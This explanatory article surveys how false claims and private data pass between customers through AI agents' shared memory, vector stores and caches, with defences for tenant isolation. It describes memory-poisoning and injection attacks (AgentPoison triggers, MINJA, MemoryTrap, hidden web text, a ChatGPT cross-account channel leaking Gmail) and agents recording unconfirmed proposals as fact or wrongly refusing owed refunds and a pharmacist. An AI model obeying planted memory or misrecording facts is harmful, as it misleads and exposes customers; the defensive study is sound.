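# How false information spreads between customers through the shared memory and caches of AI agents

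## What agents store and what customers share

Many companies use AI agents to answer customers' questions, search records and do office tasks. An agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines it as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool might be a database search or a command that issues a refund. The model requests a tool, the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the task ends.

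A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so agents store their memory outside it, in files and databases. In a chat, the program resends the whole earlier conversation with every new message, and the model can refer to earlier messages only because they are resent, as *SwiftCache* (2026) describes. Agents that run on Anthropic's servers also begin every session blank by default, according to *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's guide for developers. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) improves recall within a session but carries nothing over to the next. Developers could train new knowledge into the model instead, but an article on agent memory from the technical publisher O'Reilly estimates that this takes hours even for a small model. A saved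 note takes effect the next time an agent reads it, and a person can open, correct or delete it.

A company that sells an agent service often runs one system for many customer organisations. Each of these organisations is called a tenant, and the company intends to keep its data and users separate from those of other tenants. A tenant may have thousands of users. A shared store is any persistent place that agents write to and later read from while serving more than one user or tenant.

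### Four kinds of store

Conversation memory holds what an agent, or the program around it, has kept from earlier sessions, such as a user's preferences, a project's conventions or a mistake to avoid. Anthropic's version is a folder of up to 2,000 text files, which the agent reads and edits with its ordinary file tools. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, splits the work into three jobs. Extraction turns messages into memories and writes them to a store. Recall lets the agent search the store on demand. Injection adds relevant memories to the prompt, the text the model receives, before the model runs and without any decision by the agent. Whether recalled or injected, memories appear as text in the prompt beside the user's request.

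A vector store is a database that finds text by meaning. It stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Operators fill vector stores with manuals, help articles and records of solved cases, and agents may add notes of their own. When a question comes in, the program computes the question's embedding and looks up the nearest passages. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) outlines one search method, which arranges the entries in a layered graph and moves from each entry to a neighbour closer to the question, so that it need not compare the question with every entry. The program adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and the model uses them to write a new answer. The nearest passages are not always relevant. O'Reilly's article warns that a search can return a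 similar memory from a different task, or a fact that has since changed, and that the agent has no way to tell either from what is currently true.

A semantic cache stores earlier answers so that the operator doesn't pay to generate the same answer twice. Each entry pairs a past question's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with the answer the model gave. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes a cache that turns each new question into a list q of 384 numbers and computes its cosine similarity to each stored list e: sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖), which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. If the best match reaches a threshold, 0.90 by default, the system returns the old answer without calling the model. "Weather India" and "India weather forecast" score about 0.94, so the second question gets the first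 one's answer. This design keeps each session's entries separate and drops them after five minutes. An operator who pools entries across customers can expect more matches, but also more of what *MemBoost* (2026) calls false hits, in which the cache returns an old answer to a similar-looking question that needed a different one.

A prefix cache stores intermediate numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) at the start of a prompt, but not the text itself. The model needs these numbers to generate an answer and can reuse them when a later prompt starts with the same tokens. The match has to begin at the first token because, as *Mirage* (2026) explains, each token's numbers depend on all the tokens before it. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes how the serving software divides the prompt into blocks and labels each with a hash, a short fingerprint computed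 from the block's own tokens and the previous block's label. Changing one word near the start therefore changes the label of its block and every later block. Reusing the numbers saves computation, but the model still has to process the rest of the prompt and, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, generates a new response.

A false claim can travel through the first three kinds of store but hardly through a prefix cache, since two prompts with the same opening already contain the same claims. Prefix caches can still make answers less accurate when the label omits something that matters. In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a cache shared by several machines. Two machines ran the same base model with different adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task or a customer. The cache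 matched on the text and a few basic model details, so the second machine loaded numbers the first had computed with a different adapter. Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.64 without an attacker or an error message, though no customer's statement passed to another customer.

### Why operators share, and where they draw the line

The most obvious reason to share a cache between customers is to save money. Nearly every prompt a support agent handles begins with the same long instructions, and reading them from a cache costs far less than processing them again. For the model Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists $8 per million tokens of ordinary input and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. A semantic cache avoids the whole call and the wait for it. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) cites studies in which about 31% of queries resembled earlier ones, but it does so to support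 caches on each user's own side. The figure does not show how much more an operator would save by pooling answers across customers.

Agents without common memory also repeat each other's work. O'Reilly's article, which recommends a product from the database company MongoDB for shared memory, cites Anthropic's estimate that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team of agents about 15 times as many. The article attributes the gap to coordination, including agents fetching what others have already fetched.

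Operators may also share memory so that agents can learn from more experience. In Anthropic's product announcement *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese online retailer Rakuten credits agents that learn from every session with 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency (waiting time). These are a customer's own figures in a vendor's announcement, but they make a decent case for memory across sessions. The lessons stayed inside Rakuten's workspace, so the figures don't measure what a second company would gain from them. That probably depends on the lesson, since another company could use a fix for a browser fault but not Rakuten's returns policy. An operator with many similar customers will still be tempted to share lessons between them, because each new customer otherwise starts with an agent that has no experience.

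One setting can determine how widely a memory is shared. AWS's *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory* describes a service from Amazon's cloud division that files every long-term memory under a path. The path can name the strategy (the rule by which the service extracts memories), the user and the session. A path with all three limits a memory to one conversation. If the path omits the session, the memory is available across that user's conversations. If it also omits the user, the memory goes into a pool that covers all users. A path consisting only of a slash puts all memories into one global space. In August 2026, AWS began letting developers add up to five variables of their own to the path. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports flexible namespace variables* (2026) presents them as a way for multi-tenant applications to control isolation.

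*Isolated but Exposed* (2026), which surveys three products, reports that ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one user's account. Mem0, a memory service for developers, keeps all users' memories in the same physical database and relies on a filter to restrict each search to one user's identifier.

OpenAI and Anthropic both rule out sharing prefix caches between organisations, but an organisation here means whoever holds the account. A support platform with dozens of tenants may count as a single organisation to OpenAI. To keep its customers' caches separate, the platform has to give each customer a different cache key.

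### From one user's write to another user's answer

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe agents with shared stores by three operations: a write, a read and the agent's own work. After an agent has served a user, the system updates the store:

S(t+1) = W(S(t), u, x, y, a)

Here S(t) is the content of the store before the interaction, u the user, x the request, y the agent's output and a any action it took, such as issuing a refund. W is the write rule, which may save the whole exchange, a summary or nothing. When a later user u′ makes a request x′, the agent receives

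z = R(S, u′, x′)

where R is the read rule and z is whatever it selects from the store. The agent then produces its output and action from the user, the request and that selection: (y′, a′) = f(u′, x′, z).

Both W and R include the user, and any separation between customers can only come from how they use that information. W can record who owns an item, and R can withhold it from everyone else. If R ignores the user u′, all customers draw on the same stored items.

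Yang and colleagues illustrate the danger with three people who query a patient database. User A asks for the number of patients "last year"; the agent takes this to mean the calendar year and correctly answers 0. User B asks the same question but specifies the past 12 months, and correctly gets 2. The agent stores B's interpretation of "last year". User C then asks A's question and gets 2, which is wrong. The stored interpretation was right for B, but the agent did not store the condition under which it held.

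To establish whether a stored item caused an error, the researchers ran the later request with and without the earlier exchange in the store and compared the results. In more than half of their runs, which paired each stored rule with related requests, the ordinary exchange changed the later output. In their setup, users share an agent within a team or organisation, but the equations apply equally to separate companies if they share a store.

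Contamination occurs when a stored item makes an agent serve a later user wrongly. It requires a bad write, a read across the boundary between users, and an agent that relies on what it reads without checking it. The written item may be false, or it may be true only under conditions it omits. An agent can still avoid the error by comparing the retrieved note with the customer's current policy. A semantic cache skips that check because it sends the old answer without the model processing it.

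### Refunds close after 14 days

Suppose a support platform serves 40 companies with one agent and one vector store of lessons from past cases. One company, a shoe retailer, allows refunds for 14 days. A shopper asks for a refund 20 days after buying. The agent looks up the retailer's policy, correctly declines, and stores the lesson "refunds close after 14 days". The note doesn't name the retailer, and it is false for the other 39 companies, which all have different refund periods. Later, a customer of a furniture company with a 30-day limit also asks for a refund 20 days after buying. The two requests are close in meaning, so the agent's search returns the note, and the agent refuses a refund that the furniture company owes.

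That is accidental contamination. It would have been poisoning, which is contamination that an attacker causes on purpose, if someone had given the agent a forged policy so that it would store the 14-day rule and turn away shoppers everywhere. Anthropic's guide warns that malicious instructions in a user's message or a web page can make an agent write harmful content to its store, which later sessions then read as trusted memory.

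Leakage is one tenant's private information reaching another. For example, the agent might note that the shoe retailer quietly gives its biggest spenders 60 days, then mention this to the furniture shopper. The statement would be true, and the shopper might still get the right answer about the furniture, but the agent would have revealed the retailer's private information. Security researchers classify the two problems separately, under integrity and confidentiality. Lin and colleagues define integrity as whether stored information is still reliable enough for the later decisions that depend on it, and confidentiality as whether it reaches someone who should not have it.

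The difference matters for defence because a check on whether a note is true would let through the 60-day secret, and a privacy filter that removes company names would let through the 14-day rule. The filter might also create the problem, since the rule would have been harmless with the retailer's name attached. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which describes a commercial memory service for many tenants, likewise lists leakage separately from outdated items that spread, contradictions that persist and lost provenance. Provenance is the record of who wrote an item, when, for whom and from what source.

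The refund note can now go through five stages. The first is storage, when the agent saves the rule without the retailer's name. Sharing begins when the agent retrieves the rule for another company. Reinforcement follows if the agent records its new refusals as further lessons, so that the store soon holds several notes that appear to confirm each other. Detection comes late because a polite refusal that cites a time limit looks like any other policy answer, and a shopper who accepts it has no reason to complain. Repair then requires the operator to delete the original note and find the later notes and cached answers that came from it.

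## How false content gets into a store

The agent in the refund example wrote its misleading note after handling the case correctly, and nobody checked the note before it was stored. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four occasions on which agents write to long-term memory. An agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, or a standing rule from its developer, such as to save anything important. It may also condense a conversation when the context window fills up or the session ends, or turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. Except when it follows an explicit instruction, the model decides what to save, and it weighs usefulness more than truth. The researchers found that typically nothing checks the text before it is stored.

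Their study excludes memories that several users share, and most other experiments also test assistants that serve only one person. These experiments can show how easily false content gets into memory, but not how far it then spreads between customers.

### The agent's own mistakes

An agent that learns from its work needs a way to tell good work from bad. Dash and colleagues describe agents that treat every step as valid if it ran without an error. This check catches a crashed program but misses a wrongly refused refund, which produces no error message.

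Sometimes the user can supply the missing check. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a web-shopping agent that saved only the tasks it had carried out correctly, since a shopper can easily see whether it bought the right item. Another agent, which searched hospital records, saved everything because its users could not judge the answers. A shopper who asks about a refund is closer to the hospital case, because few shoppers know the policy well enough to correct the agent.

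Agents also save their own suggestions as facts. For example, an assistant might propose moving a meeting to Friday, get no response from the user, and record the move as agreed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two agents for unanswered proposals. Of the proposals the agents had stored, 86–100% appeared as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

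Even an accurate observation can become too general when an agent writes it down. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made a passing remark about anxiety over numbers or forms during a chat about something else, such as organising a garage. Four of the five models then mentioned the subject in 99–100% of their notes, and the fifth did so in 78%. Without the remark, the figure was 0–5%. The remark had a much weaker effect on later answers. Only DeepSeek's answers clearly left out more information that mattered to a decision after a chat with the remark than after a chat without it.

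### Emails, tickets and web pages

A support agent reads much text that its operator did not write. If it has a rule to save relevant information, a false statement only needs to look relevant to be saved. Dash and colleagues point out that the model receives the user's message, web pages and tool results as one continuous text, and cannot reliably identify the source of each part. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions will not catch a forged policy that contains none.

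Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested this with office assistants that read email. Their attacker could only send messages and had no direct access to the agent or its memory. One message falsely announced that a colleague's email address had changed, so that the assistant would later send that colleague's mail to the attacker. Across five agents and four models, about 98% of the planted items entered memory and about 60% later influenced the agent. The 98% is not very surprising, because agents of this kind tend to keep every interaction. Dash and colleagues tested two other agents and got the attacker's content into memory in about half of their attempts on average. They found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit.

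How a user presents a claim also affects whether an agent saves it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested the same claim presented in different ways. The agent OpenClaw saved it in 77% of runs when the user presented it as a procedure to follow, but in only 7% when the user presented it as a personal opinion. For Hermes-Agent, the figures were 57% and 23%. Saving few opinions is sensible, but wrong procedures can still easily get into memory, and support tickets contain many procedures.

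In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint, Faizan describes how a web page could plant a false fact in an assistant's memory. A hypothetical travel assistant opens a page about flight disruption that contains text human visitors can't see, naming a fake company as the official emergency booking provider. The program that converts the page to plain text keeps the hidden lines, and the assistant stores them as a fact. A month later, it recommends the fake company to a user whose flight has been cancelled. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reported this as research showing that attackers can dupe agents, but Faizan calls it a concept. The accompanying code is a short simulation that finds "memories" by searching for fixed phrases, without a language model. The demonstration illustrates how false content could enter a store, but doesn't show how often the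 attack would work on a real product.

### Summaries that pass the check

Agents often store a summary because the full conversation is too long to keep. The summariser selects what seems important, and Dash and colleagues found that it usually has no instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. They also describe attackers who repeat a claim so that the summariser treats it as important. Repetition may help attackers less than this suggests, since *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* found that it barely changed how often agents saved a claim.

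A summary can also look harmless and still carry the influence of its source. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated online discussions between agents and ran each discussion twice, once with a hostile first agent to reply and once with a constructive one. The opening post, the order of replies and the random settings stayed the same. The later agents had neutral instructions and read a running summary of the discussion along with the one message they were answering. The researchers ran 200 such pairs with GPT-4o mini and scored the text with Detoxify, a program that rates toxicity from 0 to 1, treating anything below 0.5 as clean.

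Every summary passed. Those from the hostile runs averaged 0.085, and those from the constructive runs 0.0007. To measure any influence that remained, the researchers compared the messages that followed clean summaries:

SPG(τ) = E[tox(v) | tox(M) < τ, hostile run] − E[tox(v) | tox(M) < τ, constructive run]

Here M is the summary, v the next message, tox the Detoxify score, τ the threshold of 0.5 and E an average. SPG stands for "sub-threshold propagation gap". The next messages had an average Detoxify score of 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the constructive ones, a gap of 0.140. For example, a summary might report that the discussion had become heated. It contains no insult for the detector to find, but the next agent still learns that it is joining a quarrel. Part of the gap came from the message that the agents read directly, and the gap was 0.097 when they saw only the summary.

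The researchers then tried cleaning the text at different points. When they removed or rewrote hostile messages before summarising, the gap fell almost to zero (0.0004 and 0.0006). When they cleaned the finished summary instead, it remained at 0.086 or 0.103, depending on the method. A detector can catch the original insult, but the summary usually scores too low to trigger cleaning. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of cleaning early, because doing so also kept the hostile message from the next agent, which would otherwise have read it directly. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only about 0.015 without any cleaning, too small to rank the methods with confidence.

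Wang and colleagues studied toxicity, which concerns tone rather than truth, and they present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a test of deployed systems. The argument for checking early probably applies to facts too. A detector could find nothing to flag in "Refunds close after 14 days", but the full case record shows which retailer has that rule.

### Why a stored claim gains authority

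Suppose a shopper writes, "I think they only take returns for two weeks", and the agent saves "The returns window is two weeks." If the next agent to read this note has no memory of earlier sessions, it has only the note's wording and can't tell that the claim began as a shopper's guess.

According to *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), agents respond to how confidently a memory is phrased, and hardly at all to where it came from. They granted requests just as readily whether the supporting claim had a named source, no source or a forged authority behind it. False memories also made them refuse requests they should have granted. A remark that had once been true could lose its qualifications in storage and then mislead all five models tested, even without an attacker. Agents ignored a label that marked a memory as doubtful, and telling them to distrust their memories only made them avoid the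 decision. The paper therefore recommends that agents preserve the speaker's uncertainty when they first record a claim, and that no decision depend on a single memory.

Lin and colleagues describe another experiment in which agents' notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on them less, which is decent evidence that the wording itself has an effect. Lin and colleagues add that a system may rank a general lesson above the single event behind it in searches. The agent would then see the lesson more often and treat it as better established, even though it rests on one case.

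The refund note needed no such boost in confidence, since the agent had taken its rule from an official policy.

### Planting an entry on purpose

Some companies already try to plant advertising in the memories of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 real businesses, that told assistants to remember a business as a trusted source or similar. Many were behind a "Summarize with AI" button, which opened the user's assistant with the instruction already filled in. Microsoft did not count how many attempts succeeded, and notes that results varied between assistants and over time. Each attempt targeted the memory of the person who clicked, not a store shared by many customers.

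*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that planted entries could work. It assumed an attacker who can add a few records to an agent's store, for instance by editing a public page that the agent uses as a source. The attacker also knows which model computes the embeddings, although the attack often worked with other embedding models too. The agent retrieves the planted records when a later request contains a particular trigger phrase, and handles other requests almost as before. With less than 0.1% of the records poisoned, the abstract reports an average success rate above 80%. The introduction gives 82% for retrieving a planted record and 63% for the whole attack, which is the better guide to harm. An ordinary customer would be unlikely to type the trigger by chance, so the attacker also needs some influence over the later request.

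Dong and colleagues' MINJA attack is closer to what could happen on a support platform. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send requests to an agent, and the agent shares one memory across all users. Each request includes a plausible but false explanation, such as that one patient's data is now filed under another patient's number. The agent repeats the explanation in its own reasoning and stores the result as a past case. When another user asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves that case and looks up the wrong person. Across three kinds of agent, 98.2% of attempts produced the intended malicious record, and 76.8% of later test requests went wrong in the way the attacker intended. The shopping agent saved only successful tasks, but this did not protect it, and the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time when the agent used GPT-4o.

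Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argued that these figures came from idealised conditions, because a real hospital system would already hold many legitimate records. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent. The attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B when the agent's memory was empty. The success rates fell to about 6% and 0% when the memory already held six legitimate entries, and rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten memories per question instead of three.

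Their criticism is partly right. Dong and colleagues had mixed ordinary requests into their tests and varied the number. When they raised it from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital dataset, but stayed above 80% on a second and in the shopping task. Sunil and colleagues tested a single pair of patients and allowed the attacker two to four malicious requests, where Dong and colleagues had mostly used 15. Their agent also searched its memory by counting differences in spelling rather than comparing embeddings, which may have favoured the legitimate records. Existing memories do seem to weaken the attack, but a test on one pair of patients isn't enough to estimate by how much in general.

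*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a newer test with a more recent model, measured storage and later harm separately. It placed one malicious instruction in the result of a tool, such as a document the agent had opened, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The test compared five memory systems using GPT-5.6-Luna. Four stored at least part of the instruction in about 98% of runs or more, and Mem0 did so in 61%. The instruction then affected 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the system. In a separate test, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. Storage stayed about as high as in comparable runs without them, but the instruction affected only 0–5% of later tasks.

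A full memory therefore did little to keep the false entry out, and mostly made it harder to find among the others. Even so, in the worst system the instruction took effect at least once in 45% of runs. A platform with 40 companies would have far more competing notes in its memory, but it would also answer far more questions, so an entry that surfaces in one task out of a hundred could still reach many customers.

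### MemoryTrap

At least one method of planting false content worked on a widely used product, Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, before Anthropic closed the gap. Cisco, the networking and security company, found the method. One of the people involved calls it MemoryTrap in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post published by OWASP, a group that catalogues software security risks.

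In Cisco's demonstration, a developer asked Claude Code to set up a downloaded project and approved the installation of the packages it needed. An installation script then overwrote the assistant's memory files for every project on the computer. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, the instructions that tell the model how to behave, so the model treated the planted text as the user's own rules. When the researchers asked where to keep a secret access key, the assistant recommended saving it in the project's source code, where others could read it, and gave no warning.

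The agent never decided to save anything, so a check on its own notes would have missed the attack. Anthropic instead reduced the authority of user memories by removing them from Claude Code's system prompt, starting with version 2.1.50. Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the computer, including any script that runs as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is reasonable for a computer with one owner. In a shared store, however, the person whose session produces a note and the person who later relies on it may work for different companies, and neither can check what the other has installed or read.

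## How customers are separated in vector stores and knowledge bases, and how the separation fails

A vector search takes no account of who owns the passages it finds, so if 40 companies keep their records in one vector store, a question about refunds will match refund notes from all of them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested shared search without any access check, and 98–100% of their attempts exposed another tenant's data. They argue that a search by user u with question q should return only

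{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here D is the whole collection, d is a document in it, θ is the minimum relevance, and P is the rule for who may read what. Ordinary vector search applies only the relevance condition, so the operator has to add the permission check.

### Labels, namespaces, database rules and separate databases

The cheapest design keeps all tenants' records in one index and labels each record with its owner's name. The application adds a filter to every search that returns only records with the current customer's label. Adding a tenant costs almost nothing, but only the application's code separates the tenants, so one search without the filter covers all 40 companies. Cockroach Labs' *Multi-Tenant AI Agents* (2026), an article from a database vendor, lists several ways the filter can go missing. A developer may add a new kind of search and forget the filter,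 an update to a software library may change how the tenant's identifier reaches the database, or an agent may write its own query without the filter. These mistakes may produce no error message, because a search without a filter is valid.

A namespace gives each tenant a separate section of the store, and every read or write has to specify a section. In Amazon's memory service, the namespace is the path under which the service stores a memory. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, a guide for developers, recommends adding an access policy that limits each agent to certain paths. If the agent's program builds a path outside those limits, the authorisation system refuses the request, so the mistake causes a failed search instead of a leak. The operator needs no extra databases but has to maintain the policies. The policies help less when one agent serves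 all 40 companies, because that agent needs permission to read all 40 paths. To keep the companies apart, the platform would have to handle each request with permissions for one company only.

Databases can also enforce the tenant label themselves through row-level security. The operator attaches a rule to the table, and the database applies it to every query. In Cockroach Labs' example, the application begins each transaction by naming the current tenant. The database then returns only rows with that tenant's label and rejects any new row with a different label. If an agent omits the filter, it still gets only its own tenant's rows, and if the application names no tenant, the search finds nothing. The application can still name the wrong tenant, and the database then gives it access to that tenant's rows. Because applications reuse database connections for different customers, the example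 makes the setting expire with each transaction so that the next customer does not inherit it.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared filters in application code with filters in the database. Across 1,000 simulated queries, the application filters leaked another tenant's data 0.2% of the time and the database filters never did. The 0.2% is weak evidence about real systems because the researchers simulated the filter bugs. The paper's sample query also includes the tenant's identifier in the query text, where a developer could still forget it, and only a rule attached to the table removes that risk.

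Their timings are more useful because they suggest that database filters don't have to be slow. With 50,000 documents, a search by tenant and category typically took 0.46 milliseconds in a single table, compared with 1.77 milliseconds when the program had to combine results from two. They acknowledge that specialised vector databases still have a significant advantage for plain similarity searches over 100 million entries.

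The most thorough design gives each tenant a separate database. If a developer forgets a filter, a query still returns only that tenant's own records, but the operator has many databases to pay for, update and monitor. Arceo and Narsing warn that duplicating the whole system for each tenant makes costs grow with the number of tenants instead of with actual use. Forty tenants with three models each would need 120 model servers, while a shared system would need three. They recommend sharing the models and separating only the data that reaches the models.

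Separate databases also need separate passwords. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports that two of 35 attacks on the credentials of such databases succeeded. The test was small, and its result probably depends more on the strength of the passwords than on the design.

For a platform with many small customers, row-level security seems the best compromise, because a rule in one place is easier to get right than a filter in every query. Cockroach Labs has an interest in recommending it, but the argument is sound.

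### Filtering before or after the search

An operator who uses labels must also decide when to filter. If the database filters before or during the search, it looks for the nearest passages only among one tenant's records. If the filter comes afterwards, the database finds the nearest passages in the whole index, and the application then discards other tenants' passages.

Filtering after the search can leave few or no results. If a tenant owns 1% of the records, spread evenly among everyone else's, and the program retrieves the 5 nearest, the filter leaves an average of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 results. The chance that nothing remains is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The program would have to retrieve 500 records to keep an average of five. With 40 equally large tenants, retrieving 5 records leaves an average of 0.125 results, and 88% of searches leave no results.

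Real records are not spread evenly. A question about a particular sofa will mostly match the furniture company's records, so filtering afterwards may work well enough. Results for refund questions will be closer to the calculation, because all 40 companies have similar passages about refunds.

Arceo and Narsing found the same trade-off in their design. Filtering after the search still protects other tenants' data, but the search misses more of the tenant's own relevant passages as the index grows. They therefore recommend databases that can apply the filter during the search. The choice affects accuracy as well as speed, since an agent that can't find the furniture company's 30-day policy may guess or use whatever else is in its prompt.

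### When the boundary is there but does not hold

Every filter depends on correct labels. Twig's *Rag Scenarios And Solutions*, a vendor's documentation, gives the example of a price list stored without a label. Filtered searches never find the list, so the missing label can go unnoticed until someone mistakenly runs a search without the filter, which does find it. A wrong label exposes the record immediately, because correctly filtered searches by the wrong tenant will return it.

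Sometimes a language model chooses the label. *AIM* (2026), a design for memory shared between agents and users, automatically classifies memories as private or shared and then enforces those labels in the index. If the classifier marks a private note as shared, the index can enforce the labels correctly and still give the note to everyone. According to the paper, no existing benchmark measured how well systems make this classification.

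A service may also check permissions on one route to a record and not on another. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested this on MemClaw, the commercial memory service it describes. The test used four groups of six agents inside a single tenant's account, and one agent in each group stored two secrets. When an agent requested a record by its identifier, the service identified the agent but checked only its tenant, so an agent with no right to read other groups' records could fetch one. The company fixed the fault the next day, and the service refused all 36 such requests in a repeat test.

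Searches also returned secrets to agents that were not allowed to see them, in 72 of 164 attempts (44%). A separate test on the same service found no leaks in 80 searches by agents from other groups, so the 44% may depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test. They built the service themselves, and they did not test whether one tenant could read another's records. The result still matters for a support platform that holds one account with a memory service and files each customer as a group inside it, because all 40 companies would then be one tenant to the memory service.

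Administrators bypass row-level security, so Cockroach Labs warns against connecting agents through an administrator's account. Agents often run under a service account, a login for a program, with broad permissions that last as long as the deployment. If that account can read every tenant's data, the rules on the table offer little protection. Arceo and Narsing describe a similar problem with tools. A tool call usually uses the agent's own credentials, so the tool may return data that the agent can access but the customer should not see.

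Staff who review memories need separate permissions too. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agents' memory operations, includes a screen where people approve, reject or merge memories. It checks that a memory belongs to the agent under review, but all reviewers share one access token, so the software cannot limit a reviewer to one tenant.

Background jobs are easy to overlook because no customer triggers them. In some systems, these jobs regularly merge similar memories, which AWS calls consolidation. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* lists a common problem in which operators check what users submit but let consolidation jobs write to the store unchecked. A job that runs across tenants can also undo their separation. For example, it might combine refund notes from several companies into "refunds usually close after 14 days". The merged note has no single owner, and if the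 job files it as general knowledge, every company's agent can retrieve it.

### Stores nobody thought of as memory

Data can also pass between customers through places not designed as memory. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes agents that run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the operator may reuse for other customers to save time. Temporary files and settings from one customer's session can still be there when the next customer's begins, and a list of the platform's databases would not include them.

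In September 2026, the security company Check Point reported that ChatGPT had a channel through which text could pass between accounts. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, ChatGPT ran each account's code in a separate container, and containers of different accounts could not contact one another. But they could all reach the same internal service for software packages and attach text to its entries. Another account's container could read that text moments later.

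Check Point used the service to pass instructions to another user's agent. The victim first had to open a prompt or shared conversation that directed the agent to the service. The agent then retrieved data from the victim's Gmail account and left it where the attacker's session could collect it, while answering the victim's question as usual. OpenAI has since closed this route. The demonstration showed planted instructions and leaked data, but did not involve agents learning a false fact from one customer and repeating it to others. The same channel could presumably carry a false claim, but an agent would need a reason to look for it there.

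### Shared memory with permissions

Tenant labels are too coarse when some memories should reach several customers and others should not. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, propose a system with a private and a shared tier. Each memory carries a permanent record of when it arose, which user and agents contributed to it, and which resources they used, such as files or databases. When agent a serves user u at time t, the memories it may read are

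M(u, a, t) = {m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)}

A(m) is the set of agents that contributed to memory m, and A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u may use at time t. R(m) is the set of resources that went into the memory, and R(a, t) is the set that agent a may access at time t. The agent can read the memory only if A(m) is a subset of A(u, t) and R(m) is a subset of R(a, t). If the agent loses access to a file, it also loses access to the memories that drew on that file.

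The rule does not stop the refund note on the platform in the example, because one agent serves all 40 companies and can open all their files. Both conditions hold, so the furniture company's shopper still gets the shoe retailer's refund rule. For the rule to help, the platform would first have to restrict the agent's access for each customer. An agent that served only the furniture company and could not open the retailer's policy file could not read the note, because the note came from that file.

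Memory systems can also leave the decision about what each person may see partly to the model. *GateMem* (2026) tested this on 91 long simulated histories from hospitals, offices, education and households. In each, many people added to one shared memory, and the agent later answered questions from people with different access rights. A patient's relative, for example, might be allowed to know an appointment time but not a test result. The benchmark's 2,218 questions also cover whether agents respect requests to delete information.

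No system did well on usefulness, access control and deletion together. In the medical histories, GPT-5.4 with an ordinary search broke the access rules on 25.0% of the relevant questions. A search that considered the user's identity and the access rules reduced this to 10.9%, but the share of legitimate questions answered correctly fell from 64.8% to 37.1%. It fell partly because the search removed useful evidence and partly because the agent refused people who had a right to an answer. In one example, a pharmacist asked for a patient's current medication and the agent wrongly replied that the pharmacist had no access.

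The same change avoided this trade-off in the office histories, where it reduced violations from 29.8% to 19.9% and slightly increased correct answers, from 74.0% to 76.0%. With the whole history instead of search results, GPT-5.4 gave 91.4% correct answers in the medical histories, with violations at 10.4%, but in the office histories it broke the rules on 33.9% of the access questions. Stronger models generally did better, so current models may have improved on these figures.

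*GateMem* tests something harder than separating companies, because the right answer depends on people's roles and relationships within one institution. The boundary between a shoe retailer and a furniture company is the same for every question, so a database can enforce it without relying on the model's judgement. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may reveal anything in its prompt, so they check permissions before any text reaches the model.

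*Who Remembers What?* (2026) tested a narrower kind of separation, between agents serving the same user. The user asked one agent to keep some work details to itself, including a project's codename, and then gave personal tasks to other agents. Some of those details appeared in the other agents' memory in 95% of the personal tasks. Adding a memory category for information that concerns only one user and one agent reduced this to 22%, which is still far too high for a boundary between companies.

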